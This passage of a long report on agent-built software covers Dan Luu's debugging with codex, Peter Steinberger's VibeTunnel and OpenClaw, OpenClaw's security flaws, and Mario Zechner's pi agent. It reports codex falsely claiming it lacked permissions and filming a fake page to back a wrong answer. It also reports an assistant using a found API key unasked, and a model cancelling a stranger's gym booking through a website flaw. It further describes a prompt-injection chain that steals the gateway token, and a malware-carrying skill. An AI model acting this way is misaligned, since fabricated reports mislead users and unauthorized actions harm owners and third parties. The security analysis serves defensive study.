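Luu had a similar experience with an older model, which he thinks was GPT-5.0 or 5.1. A feature in a web interface had stopped working, and he asked codex to find which change between two dates had broken it. Codex first named a change from after the second date, which was impossible, and then one or two others that were obviously wrong. Its next suggestion was plausible. Luu asked for proof, and codex replied that it had written a test and confirmed the result.

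Luu then asked Codex for a video made in the normal test browser, with the complete software running. Codex falsely said it lacked the permissions and offered a video from a browser controlled by a script. That video convincingly showed the feature working before the change and failing after it. Luu still suspected something was wrong, so he tried both versions by hand and found that the change had not caused the bug. Codex had filmed an artificial page it had built to produce the expected failure.

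Codex had produced a theory, a test and a recording, which made the loop look closed, but none of them came from the software with the bug. Luu found this out by running the real program himself. Watching how long the job took wouldn't have revealed it, nor would reading the plausible-looking change that codex blamed.

Even so, he began to use agents more for this work. His later experience supports Steinberger's principle, with extra precautions. When he only asked agents to explain when a bug had appeared, about half of the explanations were wrong, even after several independent rounds of analysis. Telling the agents to run code that would confirm or refute their explanations removed most of the errors. He also has them produce a video of any bug that should be visible on screen. Separate agents then examine the video and the code that made it, which reduces the errors further.

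Luu is also comfortable shipping unreviewed code, because he spent the first decade of his career at Centaur, a small processor maker that had no code review by default. Centaur shipped fewer than one significant user-visible bug a year. It had about 20 test engineers for 20 designers, and around 1,000 machines that ran mostly newly generated tests day and night. Luu estimates that testing took 55 percent of the total effort. Centaur's record is good evidence that a team can do without review if it puts that much effort into testing.

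Steinberger's testing is much lighter, and agents write the tests. He often asks the model whether there are enough, and it may then suggest a case it has missed. Luu thinks models write poor tests when someone simply asks for more. He quotes the compiler engineer Em Chu, who describes such tests as "thorough enough to smuggle a feature through human code review". The Docker tests are better because Steinberger chose what they should cover and real models had to give real answers.

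### What the tokens bought

Much of the argument on Hacker News was about money. One commenter in the thread on frontpage put Steinberger's spending at $51,000 and linked to one of his posts on X. Another put his usage at 250 billion tokens. Together the figures give an average of about 20 cents per million tokens. That is low, but plausible if most of the tokens were text the models had processed before, because an agent's model processes the whole session again at every step and AI companies charge less for repeated text. The 250 billion tokens therefore don't show how much code he got.

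Steinberger may not have paid $51,000, either. He said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that at one point he had seven subscriptions and was using up about one a day. Subscriptions can be far cheaper than buying the same tokens individually, so the sum may be the list price of the tokens. Nobody in the thread broke it down.

The same commenter calculated that the tokens had used 4.73 gigawatt-hours of electricity, as much as 450 American homes use in a year. The calculation used an estimate of 18.35 watt-hours per 1,000 tokens of an answer. The total is probably far too high, because reading text takes much less computing than writing it. Another commenter calculated about 3.3 watt-hours per 1,000 tokens for a different model, DeepSeek's R1.

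Gwern, a pseudonymous writer on AI, answered that a junior developer or an intern would have cost twice as much after recruiting, taxes and other overheads. Someone objected that Steinberger had also put in his own time, and that a contractor abroad would have been cheaper. Gwern replied that interns take up time too. Another programmer had spent about $1,500 and a little over two months on a compiler that turns TypeScript into programs a computer can run directly. He thought that without AI it would have taken him a year and been less complete. These comparisons all depend on guesses about what would have happened otherwise. A sceptic in the thread asked where the new products and more reliable services were if everyone had become so much more productive.

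The commenter who objected that Steinberger's programs were small also thought that language models rush to make a feature work and neglect security, speed and ease of maintenance. He suspected that reinforcement learning caused this, because a computer can't easily score whether code will be easy to change in a year. Closing the loop also favors working features over code that is easy to maintain. The bakery's discount test, for example, passed with both copies of the price calculation still in place.

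One reply was that a developer should split a large application into small tasks, as any team would, and add automatic checks for quality as well as function. The other was that Steinberger's assistant already combined many of the small tools. This second reply looked stronger a few weeks later, when the assistant became famous.

The commenter vidarh agreed with Steinberger that the human is now the bottleneck. He found that correcting every step wasted his time, because Claude Code often fixed a stupid mistake before he had finished typing his complaint. But when he gave up all oversight, serious architectural problems developed that took a lot of work to fix. So he moved his agents to another screen and tried to forget about them until they had cleaned up their own code, then read it and rejected some of it.

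## VibeTunnel, a tangled program that a later model partly rewrote

Steinberger ran into structural problems with his program VibeTunnel in the summer of 2025. VibeTunnel shows a computer's terminal, where a developer types commands and runs an agent, in a web browser, so that the developer can check on the agent from a phone. Steinberger and two friends wrote the first version in about a day with Claude Code. One of the friends has since called it unmaintainable. Half a year later, codex rewrote one part of it in another language, and Steinberger cited this in his December post to show how much the models had improved. Nothing else in the post comes as close to testing whether a later model can repair what an earlier one built badly.

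### A day in Vienna

The friends were Armin Ronacher, who created the web framework Flask, and Mario Zechner, who later wrote the coding agent pi. Zechner (2025) recalls in *Year in Review 2025* that Steinberger invited them to his flat in Vienna in June with no plan for what to build. They wrote ideas on a whiteboard until they found one that all three wanted, a way to control Claude Code while they were out.

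Steinberger took the Mac app. Ronacher took the backend, which starts the terminals on the computer and passes text in and out of them. Zechner took the frontend, the pages that appear in the browser, though he says frontend work is what he is least capable of.

Zechner's pages needed a backend to supply them with text, and Ronacher was still working on his. So Zechner quickly wrote one himself, in about 400 lines of code for Node.js, which runs JavaScript and TypeScript outside a browser. According to *VibeTunnel*, the launch post on Steinberger's blog, steipete.me, the team wanted a backend in Apple's language Swift, but Apple's development tool behaved differently when an agent started it from the command line than when a person clicked the play button. Ronacher spent three frustrating hours on the Swift version, then switched to the language Rust and had a working backend in another two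 or three. By the end of the day VibeTunnel had three backends that did the same job, and users could choose between them with a command-line option.

The two accounts disagree about which version was best. Steinberger's launch post recommends the Rust version because it was quick to develop and used about a tenth of the memory. Zechner remembers the Node.js version working better. He admits the details are blurry, and he may be mixing up the day itself with the weeks that followed, when the project did end up on Node.js.

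The design made that day had a flaw that people noticed only in use. Each terminal on the page opened its own connection to the backend. With the version of HTTP that VibeTunnel used, a browser allows only six simultaneous connections to the same address, so the seventh terminal stayed blank, with no error message. The team planned to fix this later by sending the text of all the terminals through one connection and labeling each piece so that the page could show it in the right terminal.

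None of the three developers thought the code was good. Ronacher said there was "definitely a lot of slop in there", but he expected that Claude could fix much of it for anyone who wanted to make the program really nice. He also estimated that agents had made them 20 times faster. Zechner was more modest, saying he thought the job would have taken at least a week without Claude Code and that they wouldn't have attempted it.

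### From weekend project to 147,000 lines

VibeTunnel grew about ninefold in the month after its release, from the 16,283 lines of code counted in the launch post to 147,226. Steinberger gave the later figure in *VibeTunnel's first AI-anniversary*, on steipete.me, along with 2,842 saved changes and 32 contributors. He hoped that the project might convince people who doubted that agents could build large programs. He put the growth at 37 times, but he started from 4,012 lines, a count that leaves out the Mac app.

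For the first weeks, the team pushed everything straight into the main version in what Steinberger called "full chaos mode". They began writing tests once things kept breaking, and by mid-July they had more than 37,000 lines of them. They moved the backend from Rust to Go and then to Node.js, and Steinberger meant to return to Rust later. He suggested that the choice of language is just an "implementation detail" for anyone working with agents.

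He paid attention to structure. He had noticed that agents left to themselves usually pick the simplest solution, "with the most technical debt", so he made them plan first and offer at least three options. He refused one patch that would have covered up a fault in how parts of the program sent each other messages, and had the whole mechanism overhauled. But each of these improvements affected only one part of the program, and in the same weeks he was adding Mac and iPhone apps, a Linux version and a tool for finding projects on the user's disk.

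Zechner says the team "ended up with a Frankenstein that worked but was basically unmaintainable" in the first version. He adds that when Steinberger made it an open-source project, it was probably too complex for anyone to join. That isn't literally true, since more than two dozen people outside the original team contributed within the month, but most of them did little. Zechner made 291 changes, Ronacher made 132, and the next three people made 163 between them. Most of the other 2,256 changes were presumably Steinberger's.

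Steinberger's own example supports Zechner more strongly than the head count contradicts him. Open-source projects mark some tasks as "good first issues", small jobs a newcomer can do without knowing the whole program. One such contribution to VibeTunnel fixed keystroke capture on a Mac but broke it on other systems, and the proper fix took days of research. When a newcomer can't predict what a small change will affect, the program is usually badly divided. But keyboards and browsers also differ between systems, so the same thing could have happened in a tidy codebase.

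Steinberger promised version 1.0 for the end of July, with the iPhone app to follow. VibeTunnel's package page later showed version 1.0.0-beta.15.1, four betas after the one he had just released when he made that promise. He stopped working on the project after about two months, mostly, he said, for the sake of his mental health. The tool worked so well that he had caught himself programming on his phone while out with friends.

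### Two sentences and five hours

He left one problem that he knew about, which was that VibeTunnel's forwarder used too much memory. The forwarder is a small program that copies text in both directions between a terminal and the server, so that the terminal can be shown in the browser. In VibeTunnel's web specification (2025), dated 1 July, the forwarder is a command inside the TypeScript server code. That code needs Node.js to run, so every open terminal had its own copy of Node.js in memory.

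The problem was less severe in the launch version, whose recommended backend did the forwarding with a 2-megabyte Rust program. The team made it worse when they moved to Node.js, which was easier to add features to. Steinberger tried to have models move the forwarding from TypeScript to Rust, Go and even Zig, a young language for programs that need close control of memory, but they failed every time. He could have done it by hand, but it would have been a lot of work and he never got around to it.

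In December Steinberger had a new reason to try. He wanted his assistant, which later became OpenClaw, to monitor his coding agents, and reading their terminals as text is far more efficient than interpreting pictures of the screen. He asked codex in two sentences to convert the forwarding system to Zig. According to his post, codex worked for over five hours and produced a working conversion on the first attempt. On the Lex Fridman Podcast he was slightly less categorical, saying that codex "basically got it right" and that he had to change one little detail afterwards. Fridman had introduced the story as the conversion of an entire codebase from a single prompt, but Steinberger described his request as "convert this and this part".

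The converted forwarder is still part of VibeTunnel. According to the README on the repository's front page, which dates from July 2025 but has changed since, anyone building VibeTunnel from source now has to install Zig to compile the forwarder. The server is still TypeScript on Node.js, and users start the forwarder with the same short command as before.

Work on the project also continued after the conversion. *amantus-ai/vibetunnel*, a listing of the repository, dates the last change to 14 May 2026, about five months later. The README specifies newer versions of Node.js than the old package page did. The team has replaced the component that draws the terminal in the browser, and an automatic check now rejects changes if the tests run less than 80 percent of the web code or less than 75 percent of the Mac and iPhone code. The iPhone app that Steinberger announced in July 2025 is still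 unfinished and carries a warning against relying on it.

### Paying off a debt or translating it

Ronacher's remark in June that Claude could clean up the slop later implies a theory about technical debt. If models keep improving, a developer can accept bad code now because fixing it later will take little effort. The forwarder is good evidence for this. Older models failed at the job in three languages over the summer, and in December a new model did the same job with two sentences of instruction. Steinberger had already decided that the memory problem wasn't worth his own time, so without the new model he would have left it alone.

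However, the two attempts were half a year apart and also used different companies' models, since Steinberger credited Claude with 98 percent of the agents' work on VibeTunnel that summer. By December he also had months more practice in instructing agents. He describes one successful run and an unknown number of failures, and he gives no memory figures from before or after. His post also mentions a refactor lasting several hours in which codex "un-slops older crimes of Opus 4.0", but it was still running as he wrote, so he couldn't report the result.

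Conversion is also a job unusually well suited to an agent. The old code specifies nearly everything the new code should do, and an agent can run both versions on the same input and compare the output. The forwarder has a narrow task and a clear boundary with the server. Somebody who wants a better structure has to decide what the parts should be, and the old code can't guide that decision because its structure is the problem.

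Suppose the developer of the bakery's program has an agent translate it into Zig while it still contains four copies of the price calculation. A perfect translation would also contain four copies. The program might run faster, but the next change in the tax rate would cause the same trouble.

VibeTunnel had a case of this on its first day. Its three backends were written in different languages but answered the same set of requests. One of those requests opened a separate connection for each terminal, so the seventh terminal would have stayed blank with any of the backends. Rewriting the backend a fourth time wouldn't have helped, because the fix required changing the page and the backend together.

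Zechner's complaint was about the whole program, and the conversion left most of it unchanged. VibeTunnel's older architecture page shows a Mac app, a server and the browser or iPhone programs that connect to it, and the current README describes much the same arrangement. A newcomer who wants to work on all of it now needs to know Zig as well as Swift and TypeScript. The required tests probably help a newcomer more than the new forwarder does, because they make a fix for one system that breaks another more likely to fail before anyone merges it. Zechner published his judgment on 22 December, within days of the conversion, but he was describing the code from June, so this doesn't show whether the program has become easier to work on. He also prefers to stay closely involved in what his agents write, and may have stricter standards than Steinberger.

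Codex may have been able to improve the design, but Steinberger asked it only to translate certain parts, which it did. He could have asked it to propose a simpler division of the whole program, and a model that can work through five hours of conversion might have made a decent attempt. But it would have been much harder to tell whether that attempt had succeeded. An error in a converted forwarder produces wrong text in the browser, whereas people discover a bad division of the program months later, when a change that should be small turns out to be large.

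The request also depended on Steinberger knowing that memory was the problem, that the copies of Node.js were using it, and which parts of the code to name. He had learned this from two months of building and using the program, and neither a slow agent nor ugly code scrolling past would have revealed it as directly. An owner who had noticed only that the computer was getting slow might have asked codex to make VibeTunnel faster and got a patch to some other part of the code.

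Steinberger dealt with most of VibeTunnel's technical debt by moving on to another program, an assistant. Zechner called the assistant "just a much better version of VibeTunnel", because users can give it orders through WhatsApp and other chat apps and don't need a terminal in a browser. He also called it a spaceship and said he hadn't yet dared to look at its code.

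## OpenClaw, built fast on code its author mostly did not read

OpenClaw, the assistant Steinberger moved on to, is the largest program he has made with agents, and far more outsiders have examined its code than VibeTunnel's. It runs on the user's computer and passes each chat message to a language model, which can respond by running commands, opening files, using a browser or writing to other people in the user's name.

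Steinberger had wanted such an assistant since April 2025 but assumed that the big AI companies would make one. By November he was annoyed that none had, so he "prompted it into existence", as he says in the Lex Fridman interview, transcribed in StationLM's *OpenClaw* (2026). The first prototype took an hour. On a trip to Morocco soon afterwards he sent it a voice message, and it replied, although he had never programmed it to handle one. The model had worked out the audio format, converted the file, found his OpenAI key on the computer and used it to get a transcript from OpenAI. He was delighted, but the assistant had found a credential and used it without asking him, which might have worried a security engineer.

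### Eighty-two days

Steinberger first called the program WhatsApp Relay, then Clawdis, then Clawdbot. Anthropic asked him to change the name because it sounded like Claude. He renamed the program Moltbot in January, then OpenClaw soon after.

The first commit, or saved change, dates from 25 November 2025. By 15 February 2026, 82 days later, the project had 10,000 commits from 600 contributors, as Willison noted, and 196,000 stars, the bookmarks that GitHub users give to projects they like. Steinberger made about 6,600 commits in January alone, more than 200 a day. He told Orosz, in the Versolexis transcript, that he had once made 600 in a single day. If he was awake for 16 hours, that is one every 96 seconds, so he can't have read them with any care. (A commit may change one line or thousands, so the count says little about how much he got done.)

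By that April, OpenClaw had grown to about 30,000 commits, nearly 2,000 contributors and close to 30,000 pull requests, according to a talk by Steinberger that AI Engineer's *State of the Claw* (2026) summarises.

### Three hours instead of two weeks

OpenClaw began with one agent and one chat service. Steinberger had to remove both assumptions from throughout the code before a user could have several agents and reach them through Telegram, Discord or Slack as well. He told Orosz that codex made the change in about three hours and that he would have needed about two weeks. The two weeks are a guess, but even if the work would have taken him only three days, codex saved him most of that time.

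This counts in Steinberger's favour. According to the argument he rejects, a developer who works through agents will let a bad structure get worse. Steinberger had read little of the code, but he saw that its basic assumptions were wrong and had them replaced the same day. He noticed because the old design had no room for features he wanted, and a developer can notice that whether or not he writes the code himself.

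The second redesign started with a pull request that let the assistant make phone calls. Steinberger wanted the feature, but it was a big new module, and he thought the program was turning into "bloatware". He remembered that Zechner's coding agent pi supported plugins, parts that users can add without changing the core. So he pointed codex at pi's folders, and it came up with a similar system for his own program. The change was 15,000 lines long, and he had made it the night before he talked to Orosz. "I care a lot about the structure," he said, and immediately added that he hadn't read all the code.

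Getting the plugins right took much longer than a night. In March the project completely rewrote the plugin system, according to BestHub's *OpenClaw's Massive 9‑Day Overhaul*. In the last week of April, a series of releases broke people's installations, and Steinberger apologised on the OpenClaw blog. The central program had become slow, some copies got stuck repeatedly trying to repair their plugins, and the connections to Discord, Telegram and WhatsApp worked worse than before. He had wanted a smaller core, partly because attackers had recently tampered with packages that many JavaScript programs depend on, but he wrote, "I underestimated how difficult it would be to get this right." Some parts had moved out of the core while others were still bundled with it, and OpenClaw checked and repaired the mixture every time it started.

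Codex could reorganise the code in a night because it could run the result on Steinberger's machine. The trouble appeared on other people's computers. There were thousands of them, each with its own set of half-updated plugins, and Codex couldn't run the code there. It isn't clear how much of the January design was left by then.

### Pull requests as "prompt requests"

Steinberger treats the code in a pull request as a description of what the contributor wants, whereas most open-source maintainers read the code, ask for corrections and merge it. He thanks the contributor, opens the pull request with his own agent and designs the feature as he sees fit. "I rewrite every pull request," he told Orosz. He asks people to include their prompts and reads those more closely than the code, since they show how the person arrived at the solution. He would be just as happy with a well-written request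 and no code. He would rather not get small fixes, because reviewing one takes him ten times as long as typing "fix" into codex.

He did this partly because, he said, the quality of pull requests had dropped as people vibe-coded features without understanding how the whole program fitted together. If one person redesigns everything that comes in, the program at least reflects that person's idea of it.

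The weakness of this approach is that everything waits for him. By late January he had merged about 500 pull requests and already felt like a "human merge button". Nobody can redesign 30,000 pull requests, yet in his April talk he still opposed letting agents accept contributions automatically, because an agent doesn't reliably know which changes fit the plan for the product. Changes that each look sensible can also add up to a mess. By May he was writing that the project was "still too founder-driven" and that too much of the reviewing, packaging and support depended on him.

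The rule against small fixes seems to have loosened since. In *The Clawtributor*, Kip (2026) reports having a first pull request merged in September. Kip is an AI agent that runs on OpenClaw on a Raspberry Pi, a small, cheap computer, for its owner Ben Welsh. The pull request fixed an OpenClaw settings page where long names ran into the next column, and it contained only a few lines of styling and some browser tests. Four more of Kip's pull requests were still waiting.

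### Counting the flaws

After OpenClaw became famous, many security researchers examined it. *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu, 2026) gives the fullest account of what they found. It classifies 470 security advisories (public notices of a flaw) from 31 January to 15 April. The first 73 came from a coordinated audit. Another 150 followed in the last 12 days of February, while the maintainers were still merging fixes for the first batch.

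A message to OpenClaw first reaches the adapter for its chat service, which checks whether the sender is on the owner's list of permitted people. The adapters had 119 of the advisories. The gateway, a central program that connects all the parts, then passes the message to the right agent. It had 121, seven of them critical. The model selects an action, and if that action is a command, another part checks whether the owner's rules allow it. That check had 77. Only 11 advisories concerned prompt injection, which is text that reaches the model and misleads it. That count understates the problem because, as *Auditable Agents* (2026) points out, OpenClaw's security policy counts prompt injection as a flaw only if it also gets past some other barrier.

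Most of the published flaws were in ordinary code. *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) calls them "ordinary software faults" that become serious because the program controls the user's files, command line and passwords. The researchers also tested whether automatic scanners would have caught the flaws. Of 217 flaws in the source code, the commercial scanner Semgrep Pro found 47 and CodeQL's standard security checks found 30. The two scanners found 67 and 75 percent, respectively, with rules the researchers had written for this type of program, but those rules also raised a great many false alarms on the live code. A developer who stops reading code and relies on an off-the-shelf scanner for security would have missed about four in five of these flaws.

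*Auditable Agents* ran a different scanner over the whole project and got 680 warnings. The scanner classed 615 as probably false, mostly because OpenClaw gives plugins wide powers on purpose. Of the remaining 65, 58 involved credentials, such as direct access to the password store on a Mac. A personal assistant that logs in to things for its owner needs some such access.

Steinberger said in April that he had received 1,142 security advisories, or 16.6 a day, and that 99 were labeled critical. Many looked AI-written and few came with a usable fix, but he had to check them all. He also objected to the severity scores. One flaw with the highest possible score concerned devices with reduced permissions, a setup he said practically nobody uses. Other attacks worked only if the owner had exposed the gateway to the open internet, against the project's advice.

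But people ignored that advice. *ASTELD* (2026) cites trackers that found about 500,000 copies of OpenClaw reachable from the internet, including more than 15,000 that an attacker could take over directly by known methods. Krebs on Security (2026) had warned in March that owners need to control who can talk to their assistant.

None of this establishes how common flaws are in unread code. A program that hundreds of thousands of people have bookmarked attracts more bug hunters than an obscure one, and nobody has given a comparable hand-written assistant the same scrutiny. The nature of the flaws is more informative than their number.

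### Anyone can be called Alice

An OpenClaw owner who used the chat service Nextcloud Talk could set the assistant to take orders only from certain users, such as "alice". Every Nextcloud account has a permanent ID and a display name that its user can change at any time, and OpenClaw accepted a match on either one. A stranger on the same server could therefore change his display name to "alice" and give orders to a program with access to the owner's files.

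The Telegram adapter had the same fault with usernames, which a stranger can claim after the owner gives them up. Suwansathit and colleagues count 13 advisories of this kind, in adapters for Discord, Matrix, iMessage and several others.

This was a design decision. The Nextcloud code listed "name" as one of the valid ways to match a sender, so whoever wrote it, person or agent, did it on purpose for convenience. One of the Telegram tests checked that a message from a permitted username got through. The fix reversed that test, so the same message now has to be blocked. An agent that checked its work by running the original test would not have found the problem, because the test passed.

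The fault kept coming back because each adapter had its own code for identifying the sender. Suwansathit and colleagues argue that one shared function, written and checked once, would have prevented all 13. The bakery's copied price calculation had the same flaw, with less serious consequences. Steinberger's warning signs wouldn't have caught this one either, because another adapter with its own small check is quick to write and works the first time.

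The Nextcloud function is about a dozen lines long, and a reviewer who asked whether senders can change their own names would have found the hole in a minute. But it is dull code, the kind Steinberger chooses not to read. He described OpenClaw to Orosz as mostly moving text around, "a lot of plumbing", with nothing really difficult in it. A mistake in this simple code was still dangerous, because the code determined who could give orders to somebody's computer.

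Suwansathit and colleagues didn't study who or what wrote each adapter, and people working separately make this mistake too.

### A shortened option and a stolen token

OpenClaw also had a different kind of flaw, a coding slip in how it checked commands. It lets certain commands run without asking the owner because they seem harmless. One is `sort`, which puts lines of text in order. Its `--compress-program` option makes it start another program, so OpenClaw blocked that option. But OpenClaw checked only for the exact spelling, and `sort` also accepts unambiguous abbreviations, so `--compress-prog` got through and had the same effect.

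Whoever wrote the check knew about the danger but got the check wrong. Reading the code would have exposed the error only to someone who remembered how these abbreviations work. The project fixed two other ways around the same check within three days that February, and Suwansathit and colleagues trace all three to one bad premise, that a program can tell from a command's text what it will do. They are probably right that more such holes would follow, but this one needed only a small repair.

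The most serious case they describe involved several parts of the program at once:

1. The gateway accepts only callers who have a secret token. One of the model's tools let the model choose the gateway's address, and OpenClaw would then send the token to whatever address it had been given.
2. An attacker who got the model to name his own server, for instance with instructions hidden in a web page, would receive the token.
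3. With the token he could connect to the real gateway and use a command that edits the list of approved programs.
4. He could add a program of his own to the list and run it on the owner's computer.

Each part depended on another part to do the checking. Someone reading the files one at a time might have found each one reasonable. This counts against Steinberger's method more than the slip with `sort` does, because he says he designs how the parts communicate himself and keeps that design in his head.

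### When the code isn't to blame

Some of the trouble would have come with any assistant with this much access. OpenClaw's users can download skills, which are files of written instructions that teach the assistant a new task, from a public site called ClawHub. One skill was advertised as providing stock prices from Yahoo Finance. Its instructions required a helper program to be installed first, and the assistant passed this on to its owner with a link. The helper was malware, and the skill did nothing with stock prices.

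OpenClaw made this easier than necessary by not checking signatures on downloaded skills and by giving their text the same authority as the owner's instructions. The maintainers can change those design decisions. But an assistant that follows instructions from strangers will sometimes follow bad ones, even if someone has carefully read its source code.

In August 2026 an Australian man asked his OpenClaw assistant to get him into a morning gym class. The model, Claude Opus 4.6, found that the gym's website didn't check who was cancelling a reservation, and it tried cancelling the spot of the person at the top of the waiting list. "It actually went through," it reported in a message that Willison quotes, and it told its owner he had moved from fourth place to third. The bug was in the gym's website, and OpenClaw had worked as intended. An assistant written entirely by hand could have done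 the same with that model and access.

### From one man to a foundation

In his February post about joining OpenAI, Steinberger wrote that he wanted to build an agent that "even my mum can use" and that OpenClaw would go to an independent foundation. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised that the company would keep supporting OpenClaw, according to *Why OpenAI just bet on OpenClaw by hiring its developer, Peter Steinberger* (Mijares Torres, 2026).

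The foundation launched in July, and the OpenClaw announcement lists six full-time engineers, including a chief architect, Vincent Koc. Steinberger still makes the technical decisions. He also leads a team at OpenAI that works on shared improvements, and OpenAI is one of the foundation's major donors. He has recruited maintainers from several companies so that OpenAI wouldn't seem to be in control.

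The new team then rebuilt a good part of the program, more or less unintentionally. They had set out to simplify the installation and improve the browser app, but both jobs required changes throughout the rest of the program. OpenClaw had put out 106 releases in 230 days, about one every two days, but now went nearly seven weeks without one. According to the project's blog, this was because the work had outgrown both the program's foundation and the team's release process. Version 2.0 came out at the end of August with more than 16,000 pull requests from 933 contributors, roughly half of all the pull requests the project had ever merged.

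The OpenClaw release notes list 6,016 of the changes as maintenance, more than a third of the total. Many are clean-up work that teams tend to put off, such as refactoring to bring scattered code together and removing a duplicate test.

A critic can fairly say that a program whose foundation needs rebuilding after nine months was badly built. Steinberger's side can answer that the rebuilding took seven weeks, though it also took a paid team and hundreds of volunteers, which a solo developer can't count on. But almost any program that grows from one user to a vast number needs a new foundation, whoever wrote the old one.

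Some users also lost their automations after the upgrade or found that the gateway no longer started, according to InfoQ's *OpenClaw 2.0 Releases with Simplified Setup and Collaborative Agents* (2026). Returning to an older version was awkward because 2.0 moves all past conversations into a database. Conversations begun after the upgrade don't show up in older versions, according to Help Net Security's *The OpenClaw 2.0 release moves your sessions into SQLite*.

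### What Steinberger says now

Steinberger has changed his mind about coordinating agents. In December he saw little use for systems in which agents hand each other work. By August his whole team had stopped running separate coding agents on their own computers and was working through one shared OpenClaw. InfoQ quotes him as saying that it "knows what everyone's working on and orchestrates it all". He added that agents on one's own machine "feel like relics of the past now". The December post had warned that his way of working wouldn't suit a bigger team, and now that he has one, the shared agent is his answer to that problem.

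In other respects he sounded much the same in April. He still opposed leaving machines to build a whole product from a specification, and he still thought it essential to turn down features. He was running five or six agents at once, down from about ten, but only because they had become faster and he spent less time waiting.

Steinberger blamed the bad week in April on a half-finished move to plugins and his own workload, not on unread code. He may be right about that week, but the 13 adapter flaws are harder to explain without blaming unread code. His public response to the security reports has mostly been about how people configure the program and how many of the reports are noise.

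Steinberger also now has far more computing at his disposal than most developers. In October he said that he had used $10 million worth of tokens in a month, according to ClawBeat's *OpenClaw creator Peter Steinberger claims he spent $10 million in tokens* (2026). That is nearly 600 times the monthly rate at New Year, when Hacker News was shocked that he had used $51,000 worth in three months. Neither figure is necessarily what anyone paid, and OpenAI provides the project with computing. But what works for him with those resources may not work for a developer with a $200 subscription.

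### Late 2026

Excitement about OpenClaw has faded. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft all sell similar assistants now, and TechSpot found that the remaining OpenClaw users use it for modest chores, such as watching an inbox for important mail or comparing flights. On Hacker News, the top commenter on the 2.0 release asked who was still using it. Companies have taken more interest. Microsoft built its assistant Scout on OpenClaw's technology, and Red Hat announced a business edition in September, according to Simplify's *OpenClaw Foundation*.

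Version 2.0 keeps passwords out of the chat history, shows where a plugin comes from before the user installs it, and cancels a standing approval if the approved automation starts to behave differently. It still leaves sandboxing off by default. According to the OpenClaw README, commands in the main session run directly on the computer unless the owner sets up a sandbox.

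## Engineers who still write the core of a system by hand

Mario Zechner, one of the three friends who built VibeTunnel, wrote pi, the coding agent that OpenClaw uses to send text to the language model and carry out the model's commands. Zechner works with agents every day, but he thinks developers should write the core of a system themselves and let agents produce no more code than somebody can review.

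Several other experienced engineers defended writing code or designing by hand in 2026, but none framed this as a reply to Steinberger's December post. Zechner and Armin Ronacher come closest, because they know him and have written about his projects. Willison was answering Zechner, and the rest wrote about their own work.

### Pi and its four tools

Zechner liked Claude Code in the spring of 2025 because it was simple. By November, he wrote in *What I learned building an opinionated and minimal coding agent* (2025), it had turned into "a spaceship with 80% of functionality I have no use for". Its system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives at the start of each session, changed with every release, which changed the model's behaviour. He wanted to decide what the model reads, so he wrote his own agent.

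Pi gives the model four tools, which read a file, write a file, replace a passage in a file and run a command. The instructions and tool descriptions total fewer than 1,000 tokens. Zechner reasons that AI companies have trained their models so heavily on this kind of work that the instructions don't need to explain what a coding agent is. Everything else is an extension, and pi comes with documentation that the model can read, so a user who wants a new feature can ask pi to write it, then load it without restarting. By mid-2026 pi had eight built-in tools, according to Real Python's *Pi*, but only the original four were on by default.

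Zechner left to-do lists, MCP, plan mode and sub-agents (extra copies of the model that each take on part of a task) out of Pi. He objects to sub-agents mainly because the user can't see what they read or missed. He agrees with Steinberger on almost every point about MCP and plan mode, and recommends one of Steinberger's own tools to anyone who can't avoid MCP. Pi runs commands without requiring the user's permission, because Zechner considers the safeguards in other agents "mostly security theater" once an agent can write and execute code. The two men have similar taste in tools but differ over how much code they will accept without reading it.

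Zechner tested pi on Terminal-Bench, a set of tasks that an agent has to complete in a terminal. In a conference talk, *Building pi in a World of Slop*, he said it came sixth on one leaderboard (Zechner, 2026). An even simpler agent, which could only type into a terminal and read the result, often beat more elaborate ones. These results are good evidence that an agent doesn't need many features. But the benchmark checks only whether the agent completed the task, so the ranking doesn't show how well it organised the code.

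Ronacher uses pi almost exclusively and thinks it was obviously made with care. He writes in *Pi* that it doesn't flicker, needs little memory and doesn't break at random. He isn't a neutral judge, because Earendil, the company he started with a friend in October 2025, now publishes pi's code, according to the address given in Agentic AI's *Pi (pi.dev)*.

After Steinberger built pi into OpenClaw and the assistant became popular, people's copies of it began sending Zechner many low-quality bug reports and pull requests. A script now closes every newcomer's first pull request and posts a comment asking for a short explanation in the person's own voice. If Zechner likes the explanation, he adds the account to a list, and the script lets its later pull requests through. Zechner says this filters out most agents because they rarely come back to read the comment. Steinberger also came to value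 a contributor's explanation above the code, but he has his own agent write a new version of the code.

### Errors that nobody feels

*Thoughts on slowing the fuck down* (Zechner, 2026), published on 25 March, begins its argument with the small mistakes agents make, such as adding a useless function in one file or a duplicate in another. Zechner wrote that people make such mistakes too, but a person who keeps making the same one learns to stop, sometimes because a colleague shouts at them. An agent doesn't learn from one session to the next, so it will make the mistake again. A developer can add a warning to AGENTS.md, which works for some kinds of error, but only after somebody has noticed the agent making them.

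No person can write 20,000 lines in a few hours, so human mistakes pile up slowly, and when they start to cause trouble, the person affected spends some time cleaning up. A developer who runs many agents and reads none of their code doesn't notice the problems until a new feature won't fit anywhere or a release deletes customers' data. By then he can't rely on the tests, because the agents wrote those too, so he can only try the product by hand.

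Zechner also argues that each agent sees only part of the program and nothing of what other agents did in their sessions. It therefore makes choices that suit the file it is working on, and the program fills up with duplicates and needless layers. He admits that large companies produce the same mess without AI, because the pain is spread over so many people that no individual suffers enough to fix anything. But he says this takes companies years, while two people with agents can do it in weeks.

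He supports this with buggy products, an Amazon outage that may or may not have involved AI, and what he hears from people at other companies. He calls this evidence anecdotal. He also aims the argument mainly at developers who run large groups of agents without supervision and trust the next generation of models to fix the result. Steinberger directed each of his agents himself, and he would deny that he had stopped feeling the pain.

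OpenClaw's chat adapters are better evidence for Zechner's argument. Thirteen advisories involved the same mistake in identifying the sender, and it caused no pain to anyone building the program because the messages still got through. The adapters also fit the step in his argument about learning, since whoever wrote them, nobody applied the lesson from one to the next.

The essay never mentions Steinberger, though it includes a joke about a grandmother whose "Claw" builds her an online shop. Zechner had been more direct in his December review of the year, where he called VibeTunnel unmaintainable. He wrote there that he had never got "armies of agents" to work, except perhaps on research, and wondered whether the secret was "just not looking at the code they produce". He complained that people who claim success with this seldom publish their work, which can't apply to Steinberger, whose code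 is public. He also wrote that "nobody knows yet how to do this properly", and warned readers against anyone who claimed to have the solution.

### Nineteen copies out of twenty

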